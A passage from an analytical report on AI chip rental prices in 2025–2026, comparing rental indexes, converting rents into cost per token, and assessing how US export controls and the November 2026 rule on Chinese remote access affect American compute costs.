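| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | No figure |

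The middle of the one-year range fell 44 per cent, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. In March 2025 SemiAnalysis described a buyers' market, with many cloud companies competing for mostly the same customers. Small companies made most of the cuts. TrendForce, relaying the Financial Times, reported that hyperscalers kept their rates largely unchanged while newer competitors pushed the average down.

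The one-year rental rate for H100s rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected it to fall further as Blackwells arrived in large numbers. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before. Rents for the A100, then about six years old, rose too. Carmen Li, chief executive of the price-data company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that neoclouds' on-demand rates for the A100, H100 and B200 had all increased by 15 to 20 per cent since January.

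Later figures come from several sources that measure different things. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reported figures from Ornn, which runs an index of chip rentals. The August figures are posted prices from the research firm AIMultiple, as reported by Akash Network (2026), which sells computing power itself. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November figures come from Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026).

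| Date in 2026 | Chip | Rate per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | H200 | About $3.15 | Ornn's index |
| August | H100 | $3.38 | Median posted on-demand price |
| August | H200 | $4.47 | Median posted on-demand price |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Completed rentals from neoclouds |
| Mid-October | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised on-demand price |
| Late November | H200 | $6.53 | "Going market rate" |
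| Late November | H200 | About $5 | SpaceX's asking price for early 2027 |

Rents were still rising in November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported month-on-month increases outside the hyperscalers of 4.4 per cent for the A100, 6.7 per cent for the H100 and 10.9 per cent for the B200.

Yet Parekh reports that by the end of November Ornn's index had dropped 16 per cent for the H200 and about 9 per cent for the B200 from their peaks early that month. Both reports can be right. If rents climbed through October and peaked in early November, November's average could exceed October's even as prices fell.

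SpaceX, which rents out the chips it acquired with xAI, also cut its hourly price for tenants of its smaller Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 to $10–12, close to what its largest customers were already paying. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), citing a SemiAnalysis report to clients, adds that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering those chips to new tenants at 23 per cent below the market rate. It has particular reasons to find tenants quickly, since most of its leases are short and many new Nvidia chips are due in 2027. The cuts also came within days of the November rule on remote access, so they may partly reflect chips that Chinese renters would otherwise have used.

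### Why the indexes disagree

In early December 2026 a B200 rented for $8.92 an hour according to Ornn, $8.24 according to Platts, the price-reporting arm of S&P, and $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis. These figures appear in Internetua's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Over three months Ornn's index rose by 40 per cent and SemiAnalysis's by 20 per cent.

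Their methods explain much of the difference. SemiAnalysis calculates its composite every hour from prices at hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces, and gives hyperscalers the most weight. It also rejects any price that jumps implausibly, and when a source stops reporting prices, it uses the last accepted one for a while. These rules protect the index from errors but may make it slow to reflect a real jump.

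SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 series is a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies, which the firm checks against actual deals, including some it arranged. Between January and March 2026 the middle of the one-year range rose by 32 per cent, while the firm's composite fell by less than 1 per cent. The survey is the better guide for those months because SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February, and list prices are a poor measure of the market when nobody can rent at them.

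Ornn's index uses completed deals. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports that it is the first index built only from recorded transactions. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans futures contracts based on it. According to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*, Ornn also adjusts for differences such as hardware. Completed deals are better evidence of what people pay than advertised prices. But when a market has nearly sold out, few deals take place, and a handful of desperate renters can move the index.

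Silicon Data (2025) says it started its daily H100 index in May 2025 with 3.5 million prices from rental platforms worldwide, and that it converts different set-ups to a common standard. CF Benchmarks (2026) launched an H100 index in July that covers only neoclouds, and noted that the market still had no widely established reference price. Excluding hyperscalers makes an index more responsive, because neoclouds change their prices more often, but it also leaves out many of the chips.

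Advertised rental rates are usually higher than the rates customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised rate for an H100 was 29 per cent higher than the rate in completed rentals. Advertised rates exclude negotiated discounts and can include offers that nobody accepts. The completed rentals may also have been larger or longer. EconoTimes warned against comparing the two rates directly because the samples and dates differed.

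Price indexes would disagree somewhat even if their methods were perfect, because renters can't easily move between sellers. In early March 2026 Ornn's index put the B200 at $2.31 an hour, while SemiAnalysis's report on that month described customers competing to pay $14 for spot use of B200s at Amazon. Tunguz found that the price difference between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers had more than doubled since September 2025. So it's safer to follow one index over time than to compare a January figure from one index with a November figure from another.

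That advice helps in assessing the claim in some reports that H200 rental prices rose by 160 per cent in 2026. If the price ended at $6.53, it would have started at about $2.50. Tunguz's figures make that plausible. Ornn's index had the B200 at $2.31 in early March, and the H200 was normally cheaper. By late April the H200 had reached about $3.15, and its price would have had to roughly double to reach $6.53 in November.

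Other series suggest a smaller increase. The median posted price for an H200 in August was $4.47, a third below November's market rate of $6.53 and 32 per cent above the posted price of an H100. But the November rate is 2.4 times what completed H100 rentals cost in mid-October. Renters may have paid a large premium for the H200's extra memory, or the November and October figures may come from very different markets. SemiAnalysis has a full set of H200 contract prices that would help to settle the question, but sells it only to subscribers.

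The 160 per cent figure therefore probably describes short-term H200 rentals, measured from near their lowest price. It could be accurate for a company that needed H200s immediately in November. It would be far too high for a company with a one-year H100 contract, and it is weak evidence about rental prices for older chips in general.

### From rent to the cost of an answer

A chip that produces *q* tokens a second produces 3,600*q* in an hour, so at an hourly rent of *r* dollars

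cost per million tokens = *r* × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × *q*).

An H100 that rents for $2.35 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at about 65 cents per million. The table applies the same calculation to other rents and speeds.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Tokens per second | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.70 | 1,000 | $0.47 |
| H100 | $2.35 | 1,000 | $0.65 |
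| H100 | $2.35 | 3,000 | $0.22 |
| B200 | $6.62 | 12,305 | $0.15 |
| B200 | $8.92 | 12,305 | $0.20 |

The assumed speed affects the estimated cost per token more than the rise in rent does. Small models run much faster than large ones, and a chip produces more tokens when it serves many users at once than when it has to respond to each user quickly. The calculation also assumes that the chip is always busy. If it is busy only half the time, the cost per token doubles.

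If temple8capital's speeds are right, a B200 at $8.92 an hour still produces tokens slightly more cheaply than an H100 at $2.35. By the earlier formula, an H100 would then be worth $2.17 an hour for serving users. The H100's rent was therefore fairly reasonable for its age, and it was high because the B200 had become so expensive.

The rise from $1.70 to $2.35 adds 18 cents per million tokens at the slower speed. SemiAnalysis said it was paying about $5 per million on average for the tokens its staff used, so the increase would be less than 4 per cent of that price. The share would be higher for the largest models, which produce fewer tokens per chip. For a company that serves a small open model at a low price, 18 cents could be the whole profit on a million tokens.

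Meanwhile, the average price of AI models fell 39 per cent from October to November 2026, EconoTimes reported, while customers used 79 per cent more tokens and total spending grew by only 8 per cent. The average is weighted by the number of tokens each model handles, so it falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company changes a price. For example, if customers buy one million tokens for $5 and another million for $1, they pay an average of $3 per million. If they then buy two million more at $1 per million, the average falls to $2. Something like this probably happened in November, since EconoTimes noted heavier use of two inexpensive Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

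Real price cuts also played a part. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices during the year to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Parekh, B200 rents rose 48 per cent after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent. A company facing both changes would have to get 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip to keep rent at the same share of its price. Better software might provide part of that increase in three months, and the company's profits would have to absorb the rest. However, a developer with a long contract would not have paid the higher rent on most of its chips.

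Competition, efficiency and perhaps investors' money kept higher chip rents from raising token prices, so the fall in those prices is not evidence that American deployment became cheaper to provide. If investors become less willing to cover losses, users could later pay more of the increase in rents.

### American companies without enough chips

A rental rate also understates a shortage when companies can't get chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, a small order, half the providers it asked had sold out. By March, customers had reserved all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet them.

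Sellers used the shortage to demand better terms. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 per cent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays, in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. A three-year minimum can hurt a start-up more than the higher price, because the start-up may not know whether it will exist in three years. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand use, because some customers would pay extra to be sure of having chips later. This suggests that those customers did not expect rents to fall.

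The largest developers were also short of compute. Tunguz quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, saying the company was making "some very tough trades" about what not to pursue because it lacked compute, although a company raising money to buy chips benefits from saying it needs them. Anthropic limited its newest model to about 40 organisations, but this is weaker evidence of a shortage because Tunguz cites security as well as capacity as reasons.

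If OpenAI drops a product because it has no chips for it, the people who would have used the product lose out, but a rental index doesn't measure that loss because no one records a higher price.

The shortage had eased for some companies by the end of the year. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (The Information) described a sudden surplus in late November. Brokers said that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to but didn't need, according to *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* (The Information). *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of these start-ups earns tens of millions of dollars a month and that rates for multi-year contracts were falling.

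Long minimum contracts probably helped cause this surplus. A start-up that needs 1,000 chips for a three-month training run but has to rent them for three years will have idle chips when the run ends. During the shortage, start-ups also had good reason to keep idle chips in case they couldn't get them back. Some of the scarcity of early 2026 may therefore have come from hoarding, which can end quickly once renters expect prices to fall.

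### Whether export controls caused the rise

The controls were in force from October 2022, while H100 rents fell for nearly three years and then rose, so their existence alone can't explain why rents changed direction. Rents also can't show what American companies would have paid without the controls, because the controls could have kept every price 10 per cent lower or higher without changing the pattern of fall and rise.

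Changes in the rules are a more promising explanation. If chips for China displace chips for Americans, looser controls should raise American rental prices, and the timing seems to fit at first. BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in mid-January 2026, and the one-year H100 rental rate rose fastest in February and March.

The additional H200s displaced too few B200s to explain the 38 per cent rise in rents. Nvidia had made about 250,000 additional H200s by early March. At IFP's rate of 0.75 of a B200 for each H200, these displaced at most 190,000 B200s, or around 425,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted worldwide. Under the illustrative elasticities used earlier for chip prices, losing that share would raise rents by only 3 or 4 per cent. Most of the displaced B200s would not have been running by March, because customers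 were waiting until June or July for new Blackwell installations.

Comparing rents in China and the United States provides another check. A restriction that kept chips in America should make them scarcer in China and more plentiful in the United States, so rents in the two countries should move apart. In spring 2026, rents rose in both. TrendForce reported higher rents in China for the H100 and other Hopper chips, and said that an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use. It attributed the increases to the cost of components, especially memory, and to growing use of AI.

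By August, renting an H200 in China cost over 140,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*. If that price covers a server with eight chips, the rate was about $3.40 per chip per hour at seven yuan to the dollar. The median posted price in AIMultiple's index that month was $4.47. A monthly rental should cost less per hour than on-demand use, so the lower Chinese price doesn't show that chips were more plentiful there. But it also doesn't support the idea that the controls had made American renters uniquely short of chips.

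### Agents, memory and credit

Growing demand is probably the main cause of the rise. JPMorgan estimated in June that companies would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, up from 10.1 million in 2025, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes. A shortage of supply alone would raise rents but reduce the computing power in use. When both rents and the number of chips rise, demand must have grown faster than supply.

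SemiAnalysis attributes the growth mostly to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and may work in groups, so one request can use far more tokens than a chat. Anthropic, whose Claude Code is a popular agent for programmers, increased its annualised revenue from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter. Image and video generation also added to demand, as did new funding for AI developers, who spent much of it on chips. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and introduces buyers to sellers, so it benefits from strong demand, but Anthropic's revenue growth is hard to explain without a large increase in use.

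Tunguz instead cites the timing of model releases, reporting that every major one since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rents. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because developers release models so often that almost any jump would fall near a release. Tunguz also accepts that changes in supply mattered.

Memory prices made the shortage worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory were heading towards four and five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their own costs had increased, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters. Expensive memory lets the owner of an H100 already in a data centre charge more, because it raises the price of a new server without adding to the cost of running the H100.

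The effect could be large, because memory makes up much of the cost of a new chip. Ornn (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that HBM accounts for over 60 per cent of the B200's production cost. HBM and ordinary memory are different products, but manufacturers can shift some capacity between them. Memory prices and demand from agents both surged in early 2026, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed to the rise in rental prices. The two are also connected, because demand for AI servers helped make memory scarce.

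Tighter credit is a weaker explanation. A neocloud usually borrows to buy its chips, so if lenders refuse or charge more, it builds less and existing chips become more valuable. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes a lending market that relies heavily on hyperscalers to guarantee deals, and warns that lending could stop once they have given all the guarantees they can. It adds that most banks still understand little about the business.

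Those limits probably slowed construction, but they also existed while rents were falling. Tight credit also reduces demand, because AI start-ups rent chips with investors' money. That doesn't seem to have happened when rents rose in early 2026, since SemiAnalysis lists developers' fundraising among the causes of the rush for chips.

Credit may matter more from late 2026. Phillips expects rising borrowing costs to make AI more expensive to provide, but high rents let neoclouds repay lenders sooner. Ornn calculates that a B200 rented at early December's rates could earn back its purchase price in about nine months. Nvidia has committed up to $118 billion to support its data centre customers and promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing power from certain neoclouds if they can't earn enough from it. If rents fall sharply, lenders will become more cautious just as Nvidia has to honour those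 promises.

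## Chinese firms renting American chips abroad, and the rule of November 2026

American and Chinese companies can compete for the same chips even when only the Americans may buy them. A Chinese company that can't buy a B300 can rent one from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, which has to order the chip from Nvidia. An American start-up further back in the queue waits as long as it would if Nvidia had sold the chip to a company in China.

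A ban on sales therefore helps American buyers only to the extent that it removes Chinese demand rather than shifting it to rentals abroad. Suppose a ban blocks purchases equal to 10 per cent of world demand. With the illustrative elasticities used earlier (0.5 for demand and 0.1 for supply), the price of chips would fall by about 16 per cent if all of that demand vanished. If 60 per cent of it moved to rentals abroad, the ban would remove only 4 per cent of world demand, and the price would fall by about 7 per cent.

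A good deal of Chinese demand moved abroad. Hutong Research estimates that foreign data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI compute. IFP projected that this foreign supply would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The increase of 1.8 million would be about twice Huawei's expected output for 2026 and 8 per cent of Nvidia's.

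### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays in the data centre, so BIS didn't regard renting it out as exporting it.

Since November 2023, CM Trade Law notes, a Chinese company's subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. A subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy a server containing these chips, but not to rent one there.

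Local operators filled the gap. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Operators may also face legal risk over past arrangements. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access.

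### Who now needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds two licence requirements, one based on who will use the chips and the other on where they are going.

| | Data centres serving Chinese companies | Shipments to high-risk countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres in any foreign country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
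| What triggers it | The supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo | Any shipment of advanced AI chips, whoever the data centre's customers are |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting |

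BIS will review licence applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, so the rule doesn't ban these rentals outright.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 B200s, which each have a TPP of around 36,000.

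A cluster that size can support a small company's research but is too small for most large training runs. Under the earlier assumptions, training Kimi K2.5 on 760 H100s would take more than seven months.

Chinese companies would also find it hard to keep their present rentals below the threshold by spreading them out. A million H100-equivalents would need more than 1,300 separate sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two connected buildings.

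The exemption for recommender systems could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on choosing which videos to show. It will be hard to police, because chips used to recommend videos can later be used to train a language model. The rule requires a licence if a data centre begins supplying computing power above the threshold for a purpose that isn't exempt, even if the chips arrived legally years before, but BIS would first have to find out what the chips were being used for.

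American companies have an advantage in the five named countries. An American cloud provider can bring Blackwell chips into Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one even if it has no Chinese customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the exempt companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American provider would still need a licence to rent Tencent computing power above the threshold.

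The rule applies to exports and foreign data centres, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. If so, a Chinese company that loses its cluster in Johor could try to rent one in Texas, where it would compete more directly with American renters. American providers might refuse such customers for political reasons, and Chinese companies might not want to depend on American providers.

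### When the rule took effect

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Press reports differ on the effective date because the rule has several dates. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), for example, reported that it would take effect in 90 days, but that is the deadline for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies.

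| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | Date on the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the full text for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, and new shipments it covers need a licence |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
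| 17 February 2027 | Ninety days are up for data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold |

A separate clause gives some goods already in transit on 19 November a further 30 days. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese companies without a licence after February will "face future export restrictions", which could leave it unable to buy new American chips.

The dates matter for measuring the rule's effect because in late November Chinese companies could still be using almost every chip they had rented before. Any early change in rents must have come mostly from new orders, from tenants who left before they had to, or from expectations.

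### What should happen to American rents

The rule is the closest thing to a natural experiment in the history of the chip controls. It targets one group of renters from a known date, and the chips they were using still exist. If Chinese renters had been raising the cost of American deployment, rents in the United States should fall as they leave.

Rents should fall modestly at first. The million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad make up 2 to 5 per cent of the world's computing power, depending on how many of the chips Nvidia made in 2026 are already running. If Chinese companies gave up all of them and didn't look for other Nvidia chips, the illustrative elasticities imply that rents would fall by 3 to 8 per cent.

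Rents for immediate use could fall further. Owners use most AI chips themselves or rent them out on long contracts, so a million vacant H100-equivalents would be a much larger share of the chips available at short notice than of all AI chips.

The benefit could be larger if the rule stopped all the growth that IFP projected for 2027. Data centres would then order 1.8 million fewer H100-equivalents for Chinese customers, or between 4 and 8 per cent of Nvidia's output, depending on how fast the company expands. On the same elasticities, removing that demand would lower chip prices by roughly 7 to 13 per cent. But Nvidia doesn't adjust its list prices to clear the market, so American buyers would probably see shorter waits instead.

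Both estimates are upper limits, because some Chinese demand will remain. BIS may approve licences, and Chinese companies may buy more smuggled chips, which come out of the same supply.

The rule could also raise American costs if it stops data centres from being built. American companies are short of powered buildings as well as chips, and South-East Asia has been adding both. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). If lenders abandon sites that American companies would have accepted, the world will have fewer places to run chips. But if American companies take over those sites under their exemption, they will gain capacity that would have served Tencent or Alibaba.

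### The first weeks

Some Asian operators started looking for American customers almost immediately. Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power, told Bloomberg that data centres in the region with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US" (relayed in Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Jain named Tencent as one of the customers being replaced but wouldn't identify any seller or buyer.

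Liquid Compute says it tracks more than 200 data centre companies, so Jain is well placed to know. But Jain's business needs sellers with spare chips and buyers who think prices are falling. Operators that offer their chips to Americans may not have found American customers, and no one has published a completed deal.

Liquid Compute's index shows B300 rents falling 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. A company renting 1,000 B300s around the clock would save about $4.6 million a year at the lower rate. The rent was still 58 per cent higher than the $4.55 charged a year earlier.

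Rents fell about as much as the theory predicts they would if all Chinese tenants left, but the rule had been in force for only five days and existing tenants had almost three months left. Unless operators had already cut rents because they expected nearly every Chinese tenant to leave, something else was probably pushing rents down too.

Rents for other chips don't show a clear effect either. In the week to 28 November, rents for the B200, H100 and H200 reportedly rose while those for the B300 fell. All four chips can serve the same models, so if many vacant chips had come onto the market from Asia, all four should have become cheaper. The rise doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because one week's movement could easily be noise and Ornn's index for the H200 and B200 had fallen from its early-November peak.

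Lenders reacted more clearly than renters. Banks and funds slowed or paused financing for Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that four loans totalling $7.8 billion were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders, though none had been cancelled. Banks were also asking for clauses on export controls before they would lend. Their caution makes sense, because a data centre repays its loan from rent, and the rent stops if its main tenant is Chinese and BIS refuses the licence.

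Suppliers also reportedly suspended some server deliveries to the region. The suspensions could help American buyers if Nvidia sends them the chips, but they help nobody while the servers sit in a warehouse pending legal review of the rule.

New chips were still scarce. Supply chain sources told the Taiwanese newspaper China Times that a B300 ordered in late November would take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, and a GB300 14 to 26 weeks. Stan cites the same report. If the rule frees chips for American buyers, those waits should shorten during 2027. The rule's first week was too early for that to have happened.

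The price of smuggled servers suggests that Chinese demand remains strong. Stan reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. If it holds eight chips, that is $425,000 per chip, or nearly seven years' rent at $7.19 an hour. Computing power had become slightly cheaper outside China but remained very expensive inside it, as we would expect if the restriction were effective. But there is no comparable Shenzhen price from before the rule, so the gap may be due more to the older ban on sales than to the rule.

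### Other reasons for the fall in B300 rents

The B300's rent was the most likely to fall even without the rule. The B300 makes up most of the computing capacity Nvidia sells, so most of the chips that new data centres add to the rental market are B300s. SpaceX was cutting its Blackwell rents in the same weeks, partly because many new Nvidia chips are due in 2027. New supply would explain why the B300 became cheaper to rent while older chips didn't, even if the rule had no effect.

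AI shares had also fallen sharply in early November, before BIS acted, with the Nasdaq losing 5.5 per cent on the 5th. An AI start-up that expects trouble raising money will rent fewer chips. Liquid Compute's comparison starts at the end of October, so the 7 per cent fall in rents it reports covers both the sell-off and the rule. The two published prices don't show whether rents fell before or after 16 November, though weekly figures would.

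The loan freeze has the same problem. On 13 November, two days before the date on BIS's press release, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped. The country's data centres were already facing an investigation into chip smuggling. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that investors were also questioning the industry's financing and returns before the rule.

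But the rule may have caused some of the earlier freeze. Teoh's report mentions possible American controls, so bankers may have stopped lending because they expected the rule. In that case, ignoring the freeze before 16 November would understate the rule's effect, while attributing the whole freeze to the rule would overstate it.

At the same time, Malaysia's government advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that Washington had blacklisted, including Singapore's Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. A data centre that lost Megaspeed as a customer would have spare chips to offer Americans even without the rule on remote access.

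Malaysia has strong reasons to enforce both measures. According to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The Malaysian government told all 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule. Strict enforcement would push Chinese tenants out faster in Malaysia than in a country with less to lose, so Malaysian data may exaggerate the rule's effect elsewhere.

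Even if Chinese tenants leave in large numbers, American renters may not benefit quickly. A Chinese company with a three-year lease may keep paying while its provider applies for a licence, which would keep the chips unavailable. An American company that takes over a cluster in Johor has to copy its data there and check that customers' contracts and privacy laws allow it. Distance matters little for training, where the chips mostly communicate with one another, but it matters more for a voice assistant whose replies have to cross the Pacific. American rents would therefore probably fall later and by less than Asian ones.

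### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be weekly rents for the same chip and contract length in South-East Asia, Western Europe and the United States, starting several weeks before the rule. Suppose one-year B300 rents fell by 12 per cent in Malaysia and 5 per cent in Europe. A market-wide cause such as the share sell-off should affect both, so the extra 7 percentage points in Malaysia would be a reasonable estimate of the rule's local effect.

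That comparison alone can't measure the benefit to Americans. Operators are offering their spare chips in both Western Europe and the United States, so the rule might also have caused part of the 5 per cent, and subtracting it would hide that part of the rule's effect. Besides comparing prices, researchers would need to find out how many H100-equivalents Chinese tenants gave up, how many of those American companies then rented, and how many stood idle.

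Nvidia's shipping records could show whether new chips also went to different buyers. If the company sent American customers the B300s it had planned to send to Malaysia, waits for American customers should shorten relative to waits in other countries. If its total shipments fell because Asian data centres cancelled orders and American ones lacked the electricity to run more chips, the rule would have cut Chinese demand without giving Americans any more chips.

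BIS's licensing decisions will affect all of these numbers. If it approves most applications by 17 February 2027, Chinese companies will keep most of their rented chips and American rents should barely move. If it refuses most of them, about a million H100-equivalents could come onto the market within a few weeks. If American rents still kept rising after that, it would be strong evidence that Chinese renters were never an important cause of the shortage.

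## Ways the export rules could raise American costs

Keeping chips from China may leave more for American companies, but the same rules could also raise their costs. Most of the ways critics have proposed start with a loss to a company that makes or sells chips. The table shows how each could affect companies that deploy AI.

| Proposed cause | Who pays first | How companies that deploy AI could end up paying |
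|---|---|---|
| Lost sales in China | Chip designers such as Nvidia | Less research, so chips improve more slowly |
| Smaller expected orders | TSMC and the memory makers | Fewer new factories, so shortages last longer |
| Limits on Chinese memory makers | Everyone who buys memory | More expensive servers |
| Chinese retaliation | Manufacturers that need Chinese metals | Late or more expensive equipment |
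| Licensing | Exporters and data centres abroad | Higher prices and later openings |
| A protected market for Chinese chipmakers | American designers that lose sales abroad | Design costs spread over fewer chips |

### Lost sales and slower chips

Designing a chip costs about the same whether Nvidia sells one million or ten million of them, so a bigger market gives the company more money and more reason to develop the next one. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates what would happen if American companies lost all their chip sales in China. Those sales came to about $77 billion in 2024, out of $318 billion worldwide. The industry spent 17.7 per cent of its revenue on research. At that rate, losing the Chinese sales would cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24 per cent.

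ITIF acknowledges that the scenario is much broader than the actual rules. It includes memory and the simple chips in cars and appliances as well as AI chips. In ITIF's mildest scenario, American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue and research spending falls by only about $1 billion.

ITIF also assumes that research stays a fixed share of revenue. It considers this cautious because it expects companies that lose revenue to cut the share too. Nvidia's accounts suggest the share would rise instead. In the year to October 2026, its quarterly revenue rose 103 per cent to $115.8 billion, while its operating expenses, which include research, rose 57 per cent to $9.2 billion. Those expenses fell from 10 to 8 per cent of revenue. If research spending grows more slowly than revenue when sales rise, it would probably also shrink more slowly when sales fall.

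Nvidia isn't short of money for research either. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, three times its operating expenses. TechInsights estimates that China would spend the equivalent of $10 billion to $12.5 billion a quarter on H200s if supply were unlimited. Nvidia could do without that revenue and still pay for all its research by buying back fewer shares.

Nvidia's actual sales to China were much smaller. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in the quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue, and then stopped, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter without sales of data centre processors to China, secwatch.observer reports. That quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4 per cent.

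The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, because it would cover only about 90,000 of them at Nvidia's reported asking price of $27,000 each. Nvidia may have sold the rest in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the report of 600,000 may be too high. If Nvidia still owns the other 510,000, they are worth almost $14 billion at that price, and it may struggle to sell them. Failing to sell them would hurt Nvidia, but it made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter.

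American rules are only partly to blame for these lost sales. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was restricting imports. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, didn't explain why the company had stopped shipping. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as clearly more cautious about China since Jensen Huang's departure in November, so Nvidia may have stopped partly by choice.

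In a shortage, Nvidia also loses little revenue by turning away a Chinese customer, because it can use the same parts to make a chip for someone else. The more a Chinese order would reduce the supply for American buyers, the less revenue Nvidia loses by refusing it. Critics therefore can't combine two common arguments, that the controls cost Nvidia a great deal of revenue and that Nvidia sells every chip it can make.

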